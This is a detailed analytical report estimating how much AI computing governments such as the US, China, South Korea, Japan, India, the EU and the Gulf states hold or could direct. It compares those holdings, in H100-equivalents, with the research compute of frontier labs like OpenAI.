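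State of AI Report's index has no chip count for Sakura. At Raffel's price of 100,000 Canadian dollars per B200 in a complete system, Sakura's subsidy would buy about 4,500 B200s, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Sakura could have more, since it presumably spends its own money too, or fewer, since some of the subsidy may pay for buildings and power.

METI helps expand the supply of computing in Japan this way, but the companies choose their customers. Through a separate programme, GENIAC, METI buys computing time for selected developers. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the fourth group of GENIAC projects in June. In an early round in 2024, METI bought time on Microsoft's cloud and limited each developer to 480 H100s for about three months.

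### What each government can direct

South Korea also has a publicly run machine, Han-gang. Telecompaper's *South Korea launches 614-petaflop national supercomputer* reports that the science institute KISTI opened it in November 2026. It was planned to have about 9,000 GPUs. At 614 petaflops, that is about 68 teraflops per GPU, close to an H100's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic, so Han-gang probably has about 9,000 H100e.

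| Country | Headline figure | What the government could direct in late 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 260,000 chips | 10,456 chips run by companies, plus Han-gang | About 21,000, plus 9,000 |
| India | 38,231 chips | 7,418 chips in subsidised use | About 7,400 if the average chip matches an H100 |
| Japan | No single total | Time for 16 GENIAC projects, plus ABCI 3.0 | Up to 7,700 for three months, plus 6,100 |

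The Japanese estimate assumes that all 16 projects get the 2024 maximum at once. South Korea's total should rise by at least 15,000 H100e in 2027, when the government's share of the second round enters service. NIPA already describes its 16,832 chips as equivalent to 23,688 B200s, but this includes the 6,376 that most users cannot have until 2027.

The governments also differ in how much computing they can give to a single project. South Korea could assign NHN's larger cluster, about 9,300 H100e, to one team, although it would have to move other users out. The Indian government has already supported a project with 4,096 H100s, but the project depended on Yotta having the chips and Sarvam paying 60% of the bill. To support a project of that size, Japan's METI would have to raise its old limit more than eightfold and compete with the cloud companies' other customers for the chips.

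## The computing held by the US and Chinese governments

Surveys of sovereign AI often leave out the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing. CNAS estimates that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in these two countries, and its index tracks how other governments are responding to that concentration. CNAS may add them in a later version. A survey by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, includes both, but it compares the motives and methods of five countries and does not count their chips.

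Excluding the US and China makes sense in an index of countries trying to catch up. But both governments control far more AI computing than Germany has in JUPITER, so they need to be included when assessing whether any state comes close to a frontier lab.

### The US Energy Department's machines

The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the largest American government supercomputers whose details are public. Its laboratories publish chip counts for the machines already running:

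| Machine and laboratory | AI chips | H100e | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max | 54,000 | Running |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | Running |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,000 | Running |
| Perlmutter, Polaris and Venado | 9,408 A100 and 2,560 GH200 | 5,500 | Running |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Not in the total | Opened November 2026 |
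| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000–25,000 | Announced |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000–253,000 | Announced |

The running machines, without Lux, come to about 110,000 H100e. That is 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Frontier's figure is low because its builders wanted fast high-precision arithmetic for simulations. Its MI250X chips are no faster at 8-bit calculations than at 16-bit ones, so each counts as only a fifth of an H100. El Capitan is about a third faster than Frontier on the TOP500's test but has six times the AI capacity.

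Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. At the price per chip assumed earlier for Britain's Zenith, $1 billion would buy about 14,500 MI355Xs, or 36,000 H100e. Lux is probably much smaller, since the money also covers the second machine.

Congress pays for Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier through DOE's budget. Scientists from universities, companies and other countries can apply for time on Aurora and Frontier, and pay nothing if they publish their results. El Capitan mostly runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for those weapons, plans two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos. It has chosen Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for both (NNSA,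 2026).

### Solstice and Equinox

Solstice would more than triple the Department of Energy's AI computing. The department announced it in October 2025 in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, and promised that construction of the smaller Equinox would begin immediately, for delivery in 2026. Equinox was due to be available in the first half of 2026. On 1 October 2026, the State of AI Report still listed both machines as announced, quoting Argonne's statement that they were "in the planning stages".

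Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for the pair, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*. The figure converts to H100e as follows:

1. Dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 chips gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second for each chip.
2. That is the GB200's speed for 4-bit numbers with zero-skipping. Its dense 8-bit speed is a quarter of that, or 5,000 trillion.
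3. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the two machines would have about 278,000 H100e.

It is much less clear who will own them. Verdict describes Solstice as a public-private partnership to which companies contribute uses for the machine. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice, what exactly it is for and where it will be, although Nvidia and Argonne both say it will be on Argonne's campus. He thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud installed in the customer's building. If he is right, Oracle may own the chips and DOE may be one of the users.

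Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* also promises DOE researchers immediate access to computing through the partnership, before either machine is built. That computing would presumably come from Oracle's cloud.

### Computing for American researchers and the military

Lux is the first machine of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science that President Trump created in November 2025, according to Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, a first group of 278 projects and a consortium of over 340 companies, universities and laboratories. The money pays for many things besides chips. Microsoft added $40 million of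 cloud and AI credits over three years, which at $2 per H100e-hour would pay for only about 760 H100e running continuously over that period.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest American equivalent to Britain's AIRR. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, pooling time on existing public machines with credits donated by companies. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot started without that budget. Its machines include two in Illinois, Delta with 440 A100s and DeltaAI with 608 GH200s, which together provide about 750 H100e. The total from the other machines and donated credits is hard to establish because projects use them at different times.

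Even less evidence is available on defence and intelligence computing. The Defense Department runs several supercomputing centres and in 2022 signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Those contracts cover every kind of cloud service, so their value can't be converted into a number of AI chips. The intelligence agencies' computing is classified. The figure of 110,000 H100e is therefore a minimum for the federal government, and there is no public basis for estimating the rest.

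### China's official total

Unlike the United States, China publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing. The figure covers private companies as well as the state. Officials give it in petaflops or exaflops (EFLOPS), and one exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The last column below shows each total divided by the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion calculations per second.

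| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Issued by | H100e, if 16-bit and dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry (MIIT) | 90,000 |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | 760,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.2 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.4 million |

The first figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the 2025 year-end figure from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the two June 2026 figures from CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) and Internet Info Agency (2026). No country could install eight times its existing computing in three months, so MIIT almost certainly changed how it measured computing in early 2025. The two June totals differ by 10%, although both come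 from official bodies.

The units create more uncertainty than the disagreement does. CGTN (2026) labels the March 2026 total as 16-bit, but many official statements don't specify the numerical precision. If some operators report speeds with zero-skipping, the true capacity is lower than the reported total, by up to half. A total in exaflops also relies on chipmakers' rated speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach in use.

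The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports a total of 1,882 exaflops for China in March. That is equivalent to about 43 El Capitans, each with about 44 exaflops in 16-bit calculations. The article also gives El Capitan's TOP500 score of about 1.8 exaflops, but it points out that the TOP500 uses high-precision arithmetic, so dividing China's total by that score gives a misleading figure of a thousand El Capitans. Nvidia's figure of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox overstates the American machines relative to China. It nearly matches China's official total for June, but the two machines would have about an eighth of China's H100e.

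### Counting China's chips

Independent estimates suggest that the 16-bit conversion is about right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips by source, using H100e throughout:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
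| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

China's AI computing is estimated at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A companion article from ChinaTalk gives nearly the same number, based on an estimate of how much computing China's AI models need, though its author describes that method as less precise.

Without the chips abroad, the total falls to 1.8 million, close to the 1.6 million implied by China's official figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, or about a third of China's computing, which implies a total of about 2 million. The margins of error are wide, so some of this agreement may be luck.

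The estimate of Chinese chips covers all sales so far, about 2.4 million chips averaging 0.37 H100e each. Huawei accounts for 78% of the computing power, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, sold the next most chips, 470,000, but together they equal only 70,500 H100e.

### What the Chinese state holds

China's best-documented state computing belongs to three telecoms companies that the central government controls. They own data centres across the country and sell cloud computing from them.

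| Company | Capacity (EFLOPS) | H100e, if 16-bit and dense | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, June 2026 | 112.7 | 114,000 | Its own and rented |
| China Telecom, June 2026 | 70.8 | 72,000 | Its own |
| China Unicom, March 2026 | 45 | 46,000 | Not specified |

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom together have about 230,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of the official national total. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) doesn't separate owned from rented chips, so some of the company's 114,000 H100e may belong to private companies. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 118.8 EFLOPS, that includes other owners' computing connected to its scheduling platform. The Unicom figure comes from Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*.

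China Mobile's revenue supports its capacity figure. The company earned 5.3 billion yuan (about $765 million) from intelligent computing in the first half of 2026. With an average capacity of roughly 100,000 H100e, that is about $1.75 per H100e-hour, similar to rental prices elsewhere. The revenue also means that paying customers, rather than the government, use most of the chips.

The computing held by China's local governments is harder to count. Technology firms and state-owned enterprises were leading the development of AI computing centres in more than 30 cities in late 2025, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025). Caixin Global's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes how cities pay for these centres with subsidies and special bonds, hoping to replace the growth they used to get from property.

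One large state site is the national supercomputing node in Zhengzhou, where the company Sugon announced 60,000 Chinese chips in operation in April 2026 (China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026)). Sugon has close ties to the chipmaker Hygon, whose chips ChinaTalk rates at about a sixth of an H100 each. If Zhengzhou uses chips of that kind, it has about 10,000 H100e, less than half as much as JUPITER.

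Sugon has since exhibited a 100,000-chip system, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls China's first domestically produced cluster of that size. The consultancy Sinolytics cautions that many of the large systems on show that month were still prototypes.

The carriers and Zhengzhou together have roughly 240,000 H100e, about a tenth of the national total. Including local centres would raise this figure, perhaps by a lot, but the rest of the total also includes computing held by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. No official breakdown separates these companies' computing from the state's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also groups all Chinese customers together.

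Much of the private companies' best hardware is outside China. ChinaTalk's largest uncertainty about chips abroad concerns a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, which also supplies ByteDance in Malaysia, expects to have more than 48,000 GPUs in early 2027.

### Idle centres and a national network

Many developers in the first wave of building assumed that government agencies and state companies would buy their computing. Demand fell short, leaving many centres idle or underused, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Competition between local governments also led to speculative overbuilding, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

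The amount of computing now idle is uncertain. China Mobile reports that over 90% of its AI computing is in use, and China Telecom reports 94%. MIIT reports that 71.4% of racks in all the country's computing facilities are occupied, but the chips in an occupied rack can be idle, and the figure includes ordinary servers. If the carriers' figures are accurate, most of the idle AI chips must be elsewhere, probably in the local centres. Demand has also grown. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI services processed over 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier.

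The central government wants to connect the scattered centres so that a user's job and data can travel over the network to wherever suitable chips are free. Since 2022 its "East Data, West Computing" policy has steered new data centres towards western provinces with cheap renewable power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes the current layout of eight hubs and ten clusters, and an online marketplace with over 200 suppliers and 10,000 business users.

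So far the network monitors chips better than it assigns work to them. Its monitoring system, at a laboratory in Shenzhen, covered 72% of China's AI computing in spring 2026. But in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), a China Mobile product manager said that how to schedule the computing, whether one authority should do it and how to share the proceeds were still open questions.

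Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on more data centres, which state companies would mostly operate. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to a government briefing in January 2025 and calls it "peanuts". The spending would average $59 billion a year, only slightly more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The plan also calls for at least 80% domestic technology. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* suggests that limited Chinese chip production could make this goal hard to meet.

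### What each government could take over in an emergency

Both governments could direct far more computing than they hold.

| | Identified state holdings (H100e) | Computing that emergency powers might reach (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 110,000, plus Lux and classified machines | Much of the 14 million that five US hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 |
| China | About 240,000, plus local centres | Most of the roughly 2.2 million in the country |

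The US government's main legal tool for getting access to companies' computing is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fulfil them before other customers' orders if this is necessary for national defence. The president could in principle order Microsoft or Oracle to rent chips to a federal agency ahead of OpenAI. The government would have to pay, and Congress has to renew most of the act's powers every few years.

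The closest precedent in AI is an October 2023 order in which President Biden used the Defense Production Act only to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Taking over a data centre outright would be legally riskier. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Another law lets the president take control of communications facilities in wartime, but whether it covers data centres is untested.

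The Chinese government can direct the telecoms companies without an emergency law, because it controls them and the Communist Party chooses their leaders. For private companies, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation, and the Emergency Response Law lets local governments requisition equipment and premises in disasters. Both laws provide for compensation, and neither was written with AI chips in mind. Chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would be harder to requisition, because their owners and the local authorities are outside Beijing's control.

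Legal control would not make the chips work together. China's centres use many kinds of chips that need different software, and China Telecom's four largest pooled clusters have only 10,000 GPUs each. A government that wanted to train one frontier model would do better to take over one large private data-centre campus, along with the engineers who run it.

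## State programmes set against other holders and against lab research

The big cloud companies each own far more AI computing than any government, and even a start-up can rent more than most governments have. State programmes can still look like the largest holders of chips outside the frontier labs, because governments publicise their AI computing more than most companies do. China's state holdings, the largest identified, equal about 28% of the computing that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 and less than 10% of what it probably has now.

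### Who owns the chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned a quarter of the total, and its own TPUs made up three-quarters of its share.

| Owner | H100e | Date |
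|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | End of 2025 |
| Google | 5.0 million | End of 2025 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | End of 2025 |
| SpaceX | 1.67 million | September 2026 |
| All Chinese companies together | 1.16 million | End of 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 460,000–700,000 | Early 2026 |
| China's three state telecoms companies and the Zhengzhou centre | 240,000 | Mid-2026 |
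| US Department of Energy | 110,000 | Late 2026 |
| Tesla | 66,000 | October 2026 |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | 34,000 | Late 2026 |
| South Korean government | 30,000 | Late 2026 |

The first row is the hyperscalers' 71% minus the shares of Google and Meta. Epoch AI is more certain of the total than of each company's share. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

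The dates of the figures favour the governments, because most of the company figures are from the end of 2025, while the state figures are at least six months newer.

The Chinese total comes from Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), which also gives 244,000 H100e for the start of 2024. The total leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and most of the chips it counts are privately owned. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its "China" category does not mean government ownership. The category includes the state telecoms companies, so their chips appear in two rows of the table.

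CSET gives China a much larger share of the world's computing, 15%, with 75% for the United States. The two estimates probably count different things. Adding smuggled and rented chips brings China to about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million sold. CSET's percentages leave 10% for all other countries, public and private computing combined. Of the chips running at the end of 2025, that is 1.2 to 1.6 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone was using.

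**CoreWeave.** This American neocloud doesn't publish a total, but its revenue gives a rough one:

1. It earned about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.
2. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so it earned roughly $910,000 an hour.
3. At $1.30 to $2 per H100e-hour, that pays for 460,000 to 700,000 H100e.

The State of AI Report lists only two CoreWeave clusters, one with 42,000 H200s and one with 8,192 GB300s. Together they equal about 63,000 H100e, perhaps a tenth of CoreWeave's fleet. A ranking based only on published clusters would place the US Department of Energy above CoreWeave, although the department has at most a quarter as much computing. State programmes probably get their reputation for size from rankings of this kind.

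Epoch AI cannot assign every chip to an owner, so its figures do not rule out a large government fleet that nobody has counted. About 3.5 million H100e remain after subtracting those owned by the hyperscalers, the Chinese companies, SpaceX and CoreWeave. But a fleet as large as OpenAI's research allocation would need about 760 megawatts of IT power even if it used only GB300s, and a site of that size would be visible from space and to the local electricity company. Several smaller classified sites are more plausible, particularly in the United States, and the figure of 110,000 H100e for the Energy Department excludes any such sites.

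Governments are by far the largest holders of AI computing among those that neither sell it nor use it for their own business. The best-known charitable example in State of AI Report's index is Denmark's Gefion, which belongs mostly to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and has 1,528 H100s. The condition about business use excludes companies such as Jane Street, a trading firm that owns 4,032 GB300s in Texas. These equal about 10,200 H100 equivalents, more than Japan's ABCI 3.0 and nearly as much as Switzerland's Alps.

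### Who uses them

Crediting chips to the party whose work runs on them changes the ranking. The hyperscalers lose most of their lead because they rent so many of their chips to others. The five labs move to the top, with about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The next two users are also inside Google and Meta. Subtracting each lab's share, and Google's cloud business, from the chips that the two companies had running leaves:

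- **Meta's core business:** about 830,000 H100e, mostly for recommending posts and advertisements.
- **Google's other products:** roughly 740,000 H100e for search, advertising, maps and everything else.

Choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram therefore takes about seven times as much computing as the Energy Department has in all its laboratories. These figures depend on Epoch AI's guesses about how each company divides its chips. Even if Meta's lab had four-fifths of the company's chips, the core business would still have the equivalent of over 300,000 H100s.

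CoreWeave drops a long way in this ranking. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of its revenue in early 2026. If its other customers paid similar prices, they had access to about 160,000 to 250,000 H100e in total.

China's state telecoms companies drop for the same reason, since paying customers use most of their chips. The US Energy Department then becomes the largest identified state user. Its scientists and weapons laboratories use the machines directly, although outside researchers and companies also get time on some of them.

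A start-up can have more AI computing capacity than most governments. Reflection AI rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. If it pays the same rate as Google, about $4.50 per H100e-hour, the contract covers about 46,000 H100e. That is nearly twice the capacity of JUPITER and more than that of all the EuroHPC machines in the table combined.

### The state programmes in one table

The next table compares the state programmes with two labs. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e (Epoch AI rounds this to 900,000) for research at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs, had about 310,000. Both figures are based on the assumption that half of a lab's computing goes to research.

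All chip figures are in H100e, and the percentages use the column headed "State can direct now".

| Programme | Deployed | Installing | Announced | State can direct now | Share of OpenAI's research | Share of SpaceXAI's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, central state | 240,000 | Not published | Draft five-year plan | Up to 240,000 | 28% | 77% |
| US Department of Energy | 110,000 | Not published | 253,000–278,000 | 110,000 | 13% | 35% |
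| EuroHPC supercomputers | 34,000 | 1,300 | 26,000 | 34,000 | 4% | 11% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 15,000 | Up to 57,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 10% |
| Switzerland, Alps | 10,800 | None | None | 10,800 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Britain, AIRR | 7,100–10,600 | None | 106,000 in total by 2030 | 7,100–10,600 | 0.8–1.2% | 2–3% |
| India | 17,300 | Not published | 38,200 accredited | 7,400 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 | None | None | 6,100 | 0.7% | 2% |
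| UAE | 4,000 | 89,000 | 2.02 million | 4,000 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,900, plus AMD chips | Up to 14,000 | 1.5 million | Up to 3,900 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| EU gigafactories | None | None | 220,000, then 600,000 | None | 0% | 0% |

Some of these entries need explaining:

- **Europe.** The installing chips are an upgrade to Leonardo in Bologna. The announced figure covers three projects, in Bologna, Barcelona and Linköping, and excludes Alice Recoque in France.
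- **South Korea.** The figures cover only chips for government projects and the public machine Han-gang. The 57,000 is for the 2027 purchase and the planned national centre, if all their chips are B200s and none go to private users.
- **India.** The conversion assumes that the average chip matches an H100, which is probably generous.
- **The UAE.** The deployed chips are those in Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, counted as one H100e each because their model is not public. G42 may also have 28,000 to 85,000 H100e in New York. This would make it the largest state-backed holder after China and the United States, but nobody has published who uses those chips.

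The Saudi entry combines two holders. Humain opened a cloud service with Nvidia's B300 chips on 1 September 2026. The service provides 1.1 megawatts (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia*). At about 2,330 watts per chip, that is roughly 470 chips, or 1,100 H100e. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology has 2,800 GH200s in its Shaheen III supercomputer, which give it more than twice as much computing as Humain's Nvidia cloud.

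Humain's cloud does serve the state. Its first customers include the Ministry of Commerce, which uses it to plan inspections, detect fraud and register businesses. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that over 90% of the cluster was in use and that Humain wants to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. That would be around 34,000 H100e, as much computing power as the EuroHPC machines have now. High use of such a small cluster is weak evidence of demand for the 600,000 chips Humain plans.

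Governments direct about 455,000 H100e through all the programmes combined, more than half of it Chinese. The total is roughly half of OpenAI's research allocation at the end of 2025 and about the same as the lowest estimate for CoreWeave.

The percentages also overstate the governments' position because they compare everything a state can direct with only the research part of a lab's computing. Saudi Arabia's figure includes a ministry's fraud detection, while OpenAI's excludes the computing used to answer ChatGPT users. El Capitan, with 44,000 H100e, mostly simulates nuclear weapons. Without it, the Energy Department's computing falls from 13% of OpenAI's research allocation to under 8%.

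### Three cases worked through

**A national research machine.** ABCI 3.0 is typical of the publicly owned supercomputers outside the largest countries.

1. It has 6,128 H200s, each worth 1 H100e, or about 6,100 H100e in total.
2. Dividing by OpenAI's 870,000 gives 0.7%.

If AIST replaced every chip with a GB300, at 2.53 H100e each, the machine would have 15,500 H100e and reach 1.8%. Changing the chips therefore doesn't change the conclusion for machines of this size.

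**One American export licence.** In November 2025 the US allowed G42 and Humain to import the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each.

1. 35,000 × 2.53 = 88,600 H100e.
2. Dividing by 870,000 gives 10%.

A government that devoted all the chips allowed under a licence to its own research would have more computing than any public programme outside the United States and China. Neither G42 nor Humain has done this. G42's chips are for a site where OpenAI is the user, and Humain had at most a few thousand chips running in late 2026.

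**The first phase in Abu Dhabi.** The 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold about 100,000 GB300s.

1. 100,000 × 2.53 = 253,000 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's projection for the site.
2. Dividing by 870,000 gives 29%, slightly more than China's share.
3. OpenAI is the expected tenant of the whole first phase. Subtracting its chips leaves the Emirati state with nothing.

Leaving out the third step would count the same chips on both sides of the comparison. If OpenAI used half of them for research, its research allocation would grow by 127,000 H100e, from 870,000 to about a million. The campus would then widen the gap between OpenAI and the Emirati state, even though the state had paid for much of it. If the UAE negotiated a tenth of the site's capacity for its universities, they would have 25,300 H100e, or 3% of OpenAI's 2025 allocation. That would be a large resource for a country of its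 size, and about four times what Japan has in ABCI 3.0.

The 29% figure is also out of date. Khazna had only begun testing the two finished buildings in December 2026, and by then OpenAI probably had 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e for research. The full first phase equals 7% to 10% of that.

### Plans compared with the labs of 2028

As a lab's computing grows, a machine that stays the same size equals a smaller share of it each year. JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has a capacity of 23,500 H100e. That would have equalled 8% of OpenAI's research computing at the end of 2024. It equalled 2.7% at the end of 2025 and equals less than 1% in late 2026.

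The same will happen to planned systems, so they need to be compared with the computing the labs will have when those systems open. The best guide is OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. At the GB300's 1,140 H100e per megawatt, 12 GW comes to 13.7 million H100e. If half goes to research, that is 6.8 million. This is a cautious figure for 2028 and later, because it leaves out any growth after 2027 and any chips more efficient than today's.

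| Plan | H100e | Possible date | Share of OpenAI's 2025 research | Share of 6.8 million | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, phase 1 | 220,000 | Late 2028 | 25% | 3% | Mostly private customers |
| EU gigafactories, phase 2 | 600,000 | Late 2029 or later | 69% | 9% | Mostly private customers |
| Solstice and Equinox, US | 278,000 | No firm date | 32% | 4% | Energy Department and companies |
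| Britain's AIRR | 106,000 | 2030 | 12% | 1.6% | Public researchers and small companies |
| Humain's 600,000 chips | 1.5 million | Late 2028 | 174% | 22% | Mostly foreign customers |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 2.02 million | 2028 | 232% | 30% | OpenAI |

The two Gulf plans are the only ones that would exceed OpenAI's 2025 research allocation, and both are mainly for companies that already lead the field or that rent computing to the leaders. In May 2025, NVIDIA announced Humain's original plan, which was for up to 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia alone over five years. With GB300s, that would be about 570,000 H100e, or 8% of the 6.8 million.

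The table leaves out the other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus, which have no named customer. The government was still revising the plan for the campus in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Press reports give the seven European sites 220,000 to 600,000 "chips", but the EU's tender already states the minimum sizes in H100e. Multiplying the press figures by 2.53, to get 557,000 to 1.52 million H100e, would convert them twice and inflate the total. Winning bidders may build more than the minimum. Even at 1.52 million H100e, the sites' combined total would be 22% of OpenAI's 6.8 million, and it would be divided among seven consortia with no common research programme.

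Governments would direct only the part of the gigafactories that public money pays for. That comes to 0.3% to 0.5% of the 6.8 million in phase 1, and about 2% if governments also spend all the phase 2 money.

China's draft five-year plan is the only state programme with enough money to buy state companies as much computing as a frontier lab has for research. Stargate UAE's projected cost works out at about $18,800 per H100e. At that price, the Chinese plan's average of $59 billion a year would buy 3.1 million H100e each year, about as much as OpenAI probably has for research now.

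Chip supply makes that total unlikely. The plan's minimum of 80% domestic technology would mean about 2.5 million H100e of Chinese chips a year, but Chinese chipmakers had sold only about 900,000 H100e in total as of the most detailed independent count. State companies also rent most of their existing chips to customers and would probably do the same with new ones. According to Chip Briefing, the research firm Bernstein expects three private companies, Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba, to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026, nearly twice the state plan's yearly average.

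### Changing the assumptions

These percentages depend partly on uncertain assumptions about how much of a lab's computing goes to research, how many H100s a newer chip is worth, and how fast the labs are growing.

The baseline assumes that labs use 50% of their computing for research, but plausible shares run from 40% to 75%. Epoch AI's totals for the labs are also uncertain. For OpenAI, multiplying the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval by a 40% research share gives the lowest estimate, 500,000 H100e, and multiplying the top by 75% gives the highest, 1.64 million. The same method gives 220,000 to 525,000 H100e for SpaceXAI.

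The smallest research allocation among the frontier labs in late 2026 is probably about 500,000 H100e. This is the low end of the range for Anthropic, and SpaceXAI may be close to it. If Anthropic pays SpaceX the same rate as Google, its monthly payment covers about 380,000 H100e, which is all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 at Colossus 2. Without the shares of Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, SpaceXAI has about 970,000 H100e, half of which might go to research. It would have less if Anthropic pays a lower rate than Google.

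| State holder | OpenAI, end of 2025 | OpenAI, late 2026 | SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | Smallest lab, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, central state | 15–48% | 7–9% | 46–109% | 48% |
| US Department of Energy | 7–22% | 3–4% | 21–50% | 22% |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | 2–7% | 1% | 6–15% | 7% |
| South Korea | 2–6% | 1% | 6–14% | 6% |

Only China's central state has enough computing to match even one lab's research allocation, and only if the comparison is with the lowest estimate for the smallest lab a year ago. The figure of 240,000 for China's central state could be too high or too low. The true figure is about half that if the telecoms companies report speeds with zero-skipping, but it could be much larger if local governments' AI centres belong in the total.

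The local centres matter most for the comparison with OpenAI. They would need about 630,000 H100e to match OpenAI's research allocation at the end of 2025. That is 26% of the higher official national total (2.4 million) or 29% of the lower one (2.2 million), and the public figures do not rule it out. The centres would need about 2.4 million to match even the low estimate of OpenAI's research allocation for late 2026. That is as much as the higher national total, which includes all the computing that ByteDance, Alibaba and the other private companies have in China.

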